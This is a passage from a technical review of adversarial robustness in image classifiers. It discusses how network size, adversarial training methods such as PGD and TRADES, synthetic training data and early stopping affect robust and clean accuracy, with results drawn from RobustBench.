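The result does not transfer easily to images, though. With ten input values between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, it takes ten billion training examples for nr^d to reach even 1. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, no conceivable dataset would be large enough at a small budget. The theorem is more relevant to models with few inputs, such as a clinical score based on a few measurements. On a diabetes dataset with ten variables, Hou and colleagues found that adversarial risk first fell during training, then rose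 and levelled off at a high value, even though the dataset is far too small for the theorem to apply.

Experiments on classifiers complicate the advice to stop training early. In 2024 Humayun and colleagues found that robust accuracy can start to rise long after training and test accuracy have levelled off, a pattern they named delayed robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues observed it in networks ranging from a small MNIST classifier to vision transformers and language models (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026). Late in training, the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions move away from the data, so the output is linear over a larger area around each example.

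Fahradyan and colleagues attribute this movement to massive activations, a few values inside the network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In a small vision transformer, 39.84% of predictions stayed the same under attack. This fell to 21.88% when they set the four largest activations to zero, but only to 38.75% when they zeroed four random ones. However, zeroing the four largest also cut clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, so it may have damaged the network in other ways, which weakens the evidence that massive activations cause the robustness.

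Hou and colleagues assume noisy labels and nearly fixed features, while the classifiers learn their features from mostly correct labels. Longer training probably does harm when there is a lot of noise left to fit, and may help when there is little. The delayed gains also appear at small perturbation budgets. On MNIST, Fahradyan and colleagues used 0.03, a tenth of what Mądry and colleagues used for their robust networks.

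### Width, depth and the choice of norm

Other theorists have asked how robustness changes with the shape of the network. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived an upper bound on how much the output of a ReLU network changes, on average, under a random perturbation. For a network with L layers of width m, d input values and o outputs, and a common starting scheme known as He initialisation, the average change per unit of perturbation is at most of order

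√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d).

The first term rises with the width m until m = L³/2, then falls sharply, leaving a constant. For a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the bound peaks at about 7.8 at a width of 500 and falls to 0.06 by a width of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that width hurts robustness in underparameterised networks and helps in overparameterised ones. They suggest this explains why earlier theorems reached opposite conclusions.

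Those labels do not fit the formula well. The peak depends only on the depth, and the formula does not include the number of training examples. A ten-layer network of width 500 already has about 3.5 million parameters for the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, so it is heavily overparameterised at the supposed turning point. Also, the bounded quantity need not rise and fall just because its upper bound does.

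The effect of depth on the bound depends on the size of the initial random weights. LeCun initialisation gives the weights half the variance of He initialisation, and each extra layer then multiplies the bound by about 0.71. Under He initialisation, extra layers raise the bound. The advantage of LeCun initialisation may be smaller than it appears, because the same factor also shrinks the scores at the start of training, and margins do not grow if the scores and their slopes shrink together.

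Bombari and colleagues point out that Zhu and colleagues average over random perturbations, which is the main reservation about these results. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, random noise has only about 1/55 the effect of a directed change of the same size, so a network can be very stable by this measure and still fail against an attacker who follows the gradient.

For linear models the choice of norm can decide whether size helps. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that if a linear model with coefficients β makes an error e on an unperturbed input, its worst squared error within a budget ε is exactly

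(|e| + ε‖β‖)².

Here ‖β‖ is the Euclidean length of the coefficients for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack. The average of this error is between one and two times the sum of the ordinary squared error and ε²‖β‖².

In one of their examples, the model predicts a number y from m weak features, each equal to y/√m plus noise of about the same size. The best predictor gives every feature a weight of 1/√m. With ε = 0.1, the terms are:

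| Features | Ordinary squared error | ε²‖β‖² for an ℓ2 attack | ε²‖β‖² for an ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

Adding features makes the model almost perfect on average but highly inaccurate under an ℓ∞ attack, while the effect of an ℓ2 attack stays the same. The example is somewhat unfair to large models, because each feature shrinks as m grows while the ℓ∞ budget does not. With 10,000 features, the attacker can change each one by about seven times its typical size. If the features kept a fixed size, the ℓ∞ term would stay at 0.01 for any m and the ℓ2 term would fall towards zero.

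Ribeiro and Schön also studied the smallest coefficients that let a linear model fit the training data exactly. As the number of features grows, the Euclidean length of these coefficients falls but the sum of their absolute values does not. In one simulation, larger models were therefore more robust to ℓ2 attacks and less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Linear models are an imperfect guide to the effect of network size, because a neural network can be widened without adding inputs. A linear model gains parameters only by gaining inputs, and each new input gives the attacker another value to change.

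### Measurements of network size

Experiments on real networks show more benefit from size. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, repeated part of Mądry and colleagues' work with 26 small convolutional networks of about 10,000 to one million parameters. He trained each network five times on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (images of clothing), and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and 20-step PGD. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off, although some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones.

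Borji's main plots average clean and robust accuracy, so a network can do well in them just by being more accurate on clean data. When Borji divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, the trend weakened but did not disappear. He trained for only 10 or 15 passes through the data and did not check whether the attacks had worked.

Gupta and colleagues checked the reliability of their attacks with AutoAttack and the Indicators of Attack Failure. They took a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and widened each in ten steps without changing its depth. They trained every network for 1,000 passes over the data, using the same settings for all networks of a given type, and measured its error under increasingly large ℓ2 perturbations. For all three types, larger networks made markedly fewer errors at the same perturbation size. Robustness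 kept improving at sizes where clean accuracy had almost stopped improving, so higher clean accuracy does not explain the whole effect.

They then compared robustness with estimates of the Lipschitz constant. The product of the layers' constants, an upper bound, showed no meaningful decrease with size, which is unsurprising for such a loose bound. They also took the steepest slope among 100 slightly noisy copies of each test image, which gives a lower bound. For the fully connected network and the ResNet, this lower bound was smaller in the more robust networks, which is the direction the law of robustness would suggest. The convolutional network did not clearly follow this pattern.

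Gupta and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 images, so any single accuracy figure could be off by about three percentage points. They trained with weight decay and kept the version of each network that had the best accuracy on a separate validation set, which is a mild form of early stopping. The experiment therefore compares large and small networks as practitioners normally train them, and does not test what happens to a large network that has fitted every noisy label.

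The best evidence for much larger models comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 existing image models on ImageNet. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers used large, visible changes that leave the object recognisable, rather than small perturbations. These included random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renditions of the objects. The attack success rate is the share of images a model classifies correctly before the change that it gets wrong afterwards.

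| Fitted separately or together | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 13.4 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| Joint fit | 12.5 points lower | 0.46 points lower |

The separate fits overstate the role of data because larger models tend to be trained on larger datasets (the correlation was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted model size and amount of data together, nearly all of the apparent effect of model size remained, but most of the apparent effect of data disappeared.

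The models compared here still differ in many other ways, and a straight line fits them only roughly. The fitted line for model size would reach an attack success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, which is implausible. It predicts a rate of about 20% for the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.14 billion parameters, but the measured rate was 10.3%. DINOv2's developers trained it on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models of similar size trained on about 155 times as many images and did slightly worse, so data quality seems to matter more than quantity.

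Training on the specific change also had a large effect. An ordinary ResNet-50 failed badly even when the geometric pattern was faint. The same architecture came close to human accuracy on patterned images after three passes of further training in which half of the images carried such patterns. The gain carried over to new shapes and rotations of the pattern but not to new colours.

Zimmerli and colleagues did not search for the model's weak points when choosing these changes. They selected the patterns and distortions without using any model's gradients, and they leave gradient-based attacks for future work. Their results show how the models handle unusual images that might occur by accident or come from an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but not how the same models would perform against PGD.

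### Less fragile but still unsafe

The theorems and the measurements conflict less than they seem to. Vardi, Frei and their colleagues describe training that continues forever without weight decay, and Hou and colleagues describe exact fits to noisy labels. The networks that Gupta and colleagues tested met neither condition. The theorem about clusters would also allow wider networks to be somewhat more robust, because it limits only the order of magnitude of the perturbation a trained network can withstand. Experiments that compare network sizes at a small perturbation budget are good at detecting such moderate improvements.

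Such an improvement can look impressive and still be far too small to protect a network at standard attack budgets. Suppose that widening a network doubles its typical ℓ∞ margin from 1/255 to 2/255. At a budget of 1.5/255, the larger network withstands most attacks and the smaller one almost none, so a plot of error against budget clearly favours the larger one. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, however, both networks fail on nearly every image.

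On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinarily trained WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet, has a robust accuracy of 0.0% under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The larger of two ordinarily trained models should make fewer mistakes on images that are blurred, partly covered or oddly coloured, but it is likely to be just as defenceless against an attacker who can compute gradients and use that budget.

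## Adversarial training: the method, its results and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop and lowers the loss on the worst perturbation that the attack finds, instead of on the unperturbed example. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues then gave it the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

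The inner maximum is the attacker's problem for a network with fixed parameters θ, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of one or two thousand images with their labels.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each image against the current network, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
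3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the correct labels.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and discard the perturbations.

The next batch needs new perturbations because the old ones exploited weaknesses of a network that has since changed.

Step 3 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if δ is the exact maximiser, the gradient of the inner maximum equals the gradient of the loss with δ held fixed. PGD only approximates the maximiser, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. If the inner attack is too weak, training can also lower the loss by making that attack fail, without making the network robust.

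### One-step training and how it fails

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the inner attack. If a forward pass through the network takes one unit of work, a backward pass takes about two, one to carry the error back through the layers and one to compute the derivatives for the weights. An ordinary update takes three units. An attack step takes two because it doesn't need the weight derivatives, so ten attack steps plus an update take 23, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary update. Bartoldson and colleagues put the multiple at nine for the usual ten-step recipe. Their own loss also processes the unperturbed images, which adds about three units.

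Taking fewer attack steps reduces the computation. The four ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with a three-step attack, which brings the multiple down to about three. A one-step attack brings it below two, but training this way can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the fast gradient sign method. Within one pass through the data, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still withstood the one-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, a term theorists also use for the unrelated problem of fitting noisy labels.

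Pan repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Over the 100 batches in which the collapse happened, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine of the angle between the one-step perturbations and the PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to zero, so the one-step perturbations no longer pointed in a harmful direction. From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images. A weak test would have missed the collapse, since accuracy under PGD with three small steps rose to 86%.

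Training did not undo the collapse in robustness because the collapse barely changed the training loss. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier steps, which was still robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on a validation set falls more than eight points below its best value. Pan combined these resets with a stronger one-step method that collapsed in two of four runs without them. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Ten-step training with weight averaging reached 50.49%, but took about two hours per run instead of one.

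Pan calculates that four successful runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images even though robustness on the test images had vanished, so the resets would not have caught it. Larger budgets are also harder for one-step methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that at 12/255, plain one-step training gave 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack, while adding noise to the images before the attack step gave 62.56% and 30.17%. Anyone who uses one-step training to save money therefore has to test the finished network with a strong attack, because the training log can look excellent even when robustness has collapsed.

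### TRADES

The min-max objective gives no separate weight to clean accuracy. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits robust error into two parts: inputs that the network already misclassifies, and inputs that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. Its loss has a term for each:

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

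Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two such lists differ. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, and gives the rest to one other class. The first term is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. The divergence is about 0.23, so with β = 5 the second term is about 1.13 and makes up most of the loss. The second term doesn't use the label and only penalises the network for changing its probabilities when the image is perturbed.

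A larger β should therefore raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer and a budget of 8/255:

| β | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.22% | 95.21% |
| 3 | 71.31% | 94.35% |
| 4 | 71.06% | 94.07% |
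| 5 | 70.98% | 93.39% |
| 6 | 70.69% | 93.07% |

As β, the weight on stability, increased, clean accuracy fell steadily as expected, but robust accuracy peaked at β = 3 and then fell too. The best setting depends on the architecture, since earlier work had found β = 5 best for WideResNets. Like weaker defences, TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the literature.

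### Averaged weights, perturbed weights and synthetic images

Three additions to the basic recipe have raised robust accuracy further. The one that requires the least computation is to keep a running average of the weights during training and use it for the final network. After each update, the average becomes τ times its old value plus 1 − τ times the new weights. Bartoldson and colleagues set τ to 0.995, which averages over roughly the last 200 updates. Pan reports that, for a ResNet-18, averaging raised the robust accuracy of ten-step training from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100, with almost no extra computation.

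Averaging the weights helps because the decision boundary can move a long way between one pass through the data and the next. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, observed this on a small artificial dataset, where robust accuracy dropped suddenly whenever the boundary jumped. At the end of each pass, their method averages the new weights with the previous ones and continues training from the result, giving the previous weights more influence as training goes on.

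Adversarial weight perturbation applies the min-max idea to the weights as well as the images. After computing the perturbed batch, the method finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss as much as possible. It computes the gradient at those altered weights, then applies the update to the original ones. This favours networks whose loss stays low when the weights change a little, and such networks tend to lose less robustness between training and test images. On RobustBench, it reached 56.17% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for TRADES on the same architecture, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. It also works on small networks such as PreActResNet-18, for which *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.09% robust and 81.11% clean accuracy.

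The largest gains have come from synthetic training images. A developer trains a diffusion model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, uses it to generate millions of new labelled images, and mixes these into every batch. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images used to train a vision transformer. With real photographs only, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine tenths of the images synthetic, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and accuracy under PGD to 73.77%. Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network only on synthetic images and measured 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack.

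Images from a generator trained on the same photographs probably help because a large network can memorise 50,000 images together with their perturbed versions, but not 50 million different ones. Pan and three colleagues asked in 2025 whether the synthetic images also inflate RobustBench scores by closely resembling the test images. A developer could check this directly with a private test set collected separately from the generator's training data.

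### Progress on the leaderboards

RobustBench records how far these methods have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The numbers in each WideResNet's name give its depth, then its width as a multiple of a basic ResNet's.

| Year | Main change | Architecture | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Min-max training with PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
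| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Adversarial weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
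| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Better training methods account for less than half of the 30-point rise. Among WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra or synthetic images, the best entry has 58.04% robust accuracy, 14 points above the 2018 result. The effect of data is clearest in the larger network from 2020. When its developers trained it without the extra photographs, it had only 57.14% robust and 85.29% clean accuracy.

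The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer, which is not on the leaderboard, did better, with 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. Much of its lead came from longer training, since the same architecture reached 72.17% robust accuracy after a fifth as many passes through the data.

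These are large improvements on a network that fails every time, but the improved networks are still far from safe. The 2024 network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack and 2,629 under AutoAttack. The attack makes it fail on another 1,997 images, about one in five of the test set. Most of those perturbed images still fit their original labels.

Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. For CIFAR-100, also at 8/255, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists a best robust accuracy of 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy. For ImageNet at half that budget, 4/255, its top entry in May 2026 was a vision transformer called Swin-L, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. The list omits a much stronger result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection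 of about a billion web images, and beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. Since that record was just under 60%, their network reached about 71%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying how an ordinary network of the same design would have done. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled this gap for 186 networks from RobustBench. For each one, Bunzel subtracted the published clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, or a closely related one where no exact figure existed. The mean losses, in percentage points, were:

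| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 |

The last column is more trustworthy because 94 of the 184 matches used a related architecture rather than the same one. For example, Bunzel compared the large WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. But exact matches are scarce for some datasets, and CIFAR-100 has only ten. All the ImageNet matches are exact, and the accuracy loss of 8.52 points there means about one more error for every twelve ordinary images.

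These means combine networks from several years, so they overstate how much accuracy a developer would lose today. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ track have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, against 87.49% for the whole track. However, many of the robust networks were trained on extra photographs or millions of synthetic images, while most of the ordinary CIFAR networks were not. With the same data, the ordinary networks would probably have been more accurate, and the gap larger. Bunzel ranks the MeanSparse network first by its uncorrected AutoAttack score, but this doesn't affect the clean-accuracy gaps.

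Whether adversarial training is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur, because the extra errors on clean inputs occur every day, while a hospital or carmaker benefits only when somebody attacks. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, while the best version adversarially trained without extra real images has 92.16% and 67.73%. The robust version makes fewer errors in total only if attackers perturb more than about 3.7% of the inputs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ordinary training gives 76.52% and 0%, and one adversarially trained version has 64.02% and 34.96%, which puts the break-even point at about 26%. These calculations treat all errors alike, but an attacker can choose the moment and the error that do the most harm.

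### Whether the trade-off is inherent

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue that better training could never remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of input feature. One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses the sign of their average is right more than 99.8% of the time.

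An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 2η, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class but hardly changes the strong feature. When an input's strong feature indicates +1 and its weak features indicate −1, the correct answer without an attack is almost always −1, so an accurate classifier must answer −1. But the attacker can turn most ordinary +1 examples into such inputs, for which a robust classifier must answer +1. Because no classifier can give both answers, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature is correct and δ is the clean error. With p = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy, this limit is 19%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

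More data cannot help here, because the limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution perfectly. It is still unknown whether this limit applies to photographs. The results with synthetic images suggest that limited data caused much of the gap on CIFAR-10. If the earlier networks had reached an inherent limit, new training images could not have raised clean and robust accuracy by 17 points each. Wu and colleagues' best network classifies 95.76% of clean images correctly, a higher share than RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

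Some trade-off remains even with plentiful synthetic data, though it is much smaller than the early results suggested. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison has 99.50% clean accuracy, nearly four points more. Lowering β from 3 to 2 also raised clean accuracy by 0.86 points and reduced robust accuracy by 0.09 points.

Combining two networks can also improve the trade-off. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. It gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, but running two large networks takes more computation for every prediction. The theorem allows such an improvement whenever the robust network falls short of the limit. Nobody has yet shown where that limit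 lies for natural images. The evidence favours a real but modest trade-off on CIFAR-10 and a less certain one on harder datasets.

### Perturbations that training did not include

Adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations it generates. For example, training within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 never includes the much larger changes to single pixels that an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows. Some protection carries over between norms, and the architecture affects how much. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first layer of vision transformers, which cuts an image into separate patches, with a small stack of convolutions. Together with changes to the training scheme, this made the networks more robust to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and improved their robustness to unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks even more.

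Adversarial training protects less dependably against weather and sensor noise. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. One explanation they cite is that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad, low-frequency patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

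Adversarial training improves average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Across many kinds of corruption, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 averages 73.46%, while an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 averages 76.78%, despite being nine points less accurate on clean images. Methods designed for corruptions reach 92.78%. On ImageNet, however, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 averages 36.09% on corrupted images, below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50. A carmaker that adds adversarial training to a camera system would have to repeat its fog tests, since the new network may fail tests that the old one passed.

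## What model size, data and compute buy in adversarial training

The leaderboard does not show the separate effects of network size, training time and data, because all three grew together. Experiments that vary one factor at a time have had mixed results. One early surprise was that longer training can make a network less robust.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, carrying on after the network fits its training set usually does little harm to test accuracy. Adversarial training is different, as Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy throughout training. On test images it peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each update). Accuracy on perturbed training images went on rising, but on test images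 it fell to 48.6% by the end. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

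For ImageNet, they continued training a network that other researchers had released, and its accuracy in the last few passes varied by several points.

Part of the progress credited to better methods comes from the choice of when to stop training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Basic adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES on the same architecture and attack. Choosing the stopping point by test accuracy gives a slight unfair advantage, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. On a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, this gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used test accuracy.

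They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the smaller network:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanking a square patch) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra photographs, labelled by another network | 59.8% | 52.9% |

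By the end of training, no remedy used alone did better than early stopping, but combining early stopping with extra photographs gave a clear gain. With the extra photographs, robust accuracy fluctuated by several points late in training but did not decline steadily, which suggests that a shortage of data is a large part of the problem.

Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of increasing width and found that, at every width, robust accuracy ended well below its peak during training. Both peak and final accuracy still improved as the networks grew, apart from a double-descent bump. Longer training and more parameters both let a network fit its training set more closely, but only longer training reduced robustness.

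Early stopping sacrifices some clean accuracy, which is usually still rising when robust accuracy peaks. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this by replacing the ReLU units of a ResNet-18 with SiLU units. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, whereas SiLU, defined as x · sigmoid(x), curves smoothly. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the ReLU network had 82.46% robust accuracy on training images and 49.25% on test images, compared with 56.15% and 48.91% for the SiLU network. The gap narrowed from about 33 percentage points to 7 because training accuracy fell, while test accuracy barely changed.

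Switching from ReLU to SiLU helped more on CIFAR-100, where it raised final robust accuracy from 18.81% to 24.29%. An early-stopped ReLU network reached 25.91%, so SiLU mostly made early stopping unnecessary but did not improve on it. With SiLU, the double-descent bump also disappeared as the network widened.

### When extra parameters hurt

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived an exact formula for how size affects robustness in a random-features model with N hidden units. The target is a linear function of d inputs plus noise, and adversarial training on n examples fits only the output weights. The formula gives the average squared error when each input receives its worst perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most ε, in the limit where N, n and d grow in fixed proportions. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, the errors from gradient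 descent closely matched the formula.

Without an attacker, the formula gives double descent, and the error is lowest when the model is infinitely wide. With an attack budget of up to 0.5, three examples per input value and no noise, the error is lowest at a finite width with more units than examples, and widening the model further raises the error. With far more data and a budget of 0.1, the error in some settings rises with every added unit. For budgets of 1 or more, the trained model does worse at every width than a model that always predicts zero.

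The last result reflects the strength of the attack more than the size of the model, so the results for small budgets are better evidence that size can hurt. The noise-free answer has a standard deviation of 1, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker shift the true function's output by 1. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, even a model that has learned the true function perfectly has a worst-case squared error of about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero.

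Hassani and Javanmard do not contradict the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. They point out that a smaller model may leave the noise unfitted and still have a small Lipschitz constant. Their model also cannot learn its features, and Bombari and colleagues proved that ordinary training leaves such models sensitive to small input changes at any width.

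Practical networks do learn features, and for them the harm from width seems to come mainly from poor tuning. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy into two requirements: the network must classify the image correctly, and no perturbation within the budget may change its prediction. They call the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the prediction is right, perturbation stability. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose weight β sets how strongly the loss penalises unstable predictions, and attacked them with 20-step PGD:

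| Width factor | Stability at β = 6 | Robust accuracy at β = 6 | Best β | Robust accuracy at best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

At the usual setting of β = 6, the wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable, and doubling the width from 5 to 10 did not improve robustness. When β was tuned separately for each width, the widest network was the most robust. Researchers had often tuned β on a small network and reused the value on a large one, which hid some of the benefit of width. Wu and colleagues also traced robust overfitting to stability, which declined during training while clean accuracy held up.

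Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability with an upper bound on how steeply the loss can rise as the input changes. The bound grows as the square root of the width, so a network ten times as wide could be about three times as steep. The bound does not show that wider networks are actually steeper, and it assumes that the weights stay close to their random starting values. But the slopes they measured during training also increased with width.

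One way to avoid repeated tuning is to find the best β on a thin network, record the ratio between the clean and stability terms of its loss, and adjust β to keep that ratio when training a wider network. At width factor 10, this method gave 56.46% robust accuracy and took 50 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for trying six values of β. Under AutoAttack, the network scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Early-stopped basic training scored 53.42% on a network twice as wide, so much of TRADES's nine-point leaderboard lead over the 2018 network may also come from when training stopped.

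Recent recipes use a smaller β on larger networks. The best vision transformer, for example, used β = 3. A network trained on millions of synthetic images probably needs a smaller penalty to stay stable on new images.

### What theory says about long training

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, offer an explanation for robust overfitting. They analyse very wide networks that stay close to their linear approximation, trained with squared loss. In ordinary training for a time t, the errors on the training examples shrink according to the factor

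exp(−Θt),

where Θ is a matrix that describes how much an update on one example affects the others. Adversarial training gives the same formula with t replaced by a diagonal matrix Ξ(t), which contains a separate time for each example. In effect each example has its own clock, and the attack speeds up some clocks more than others.

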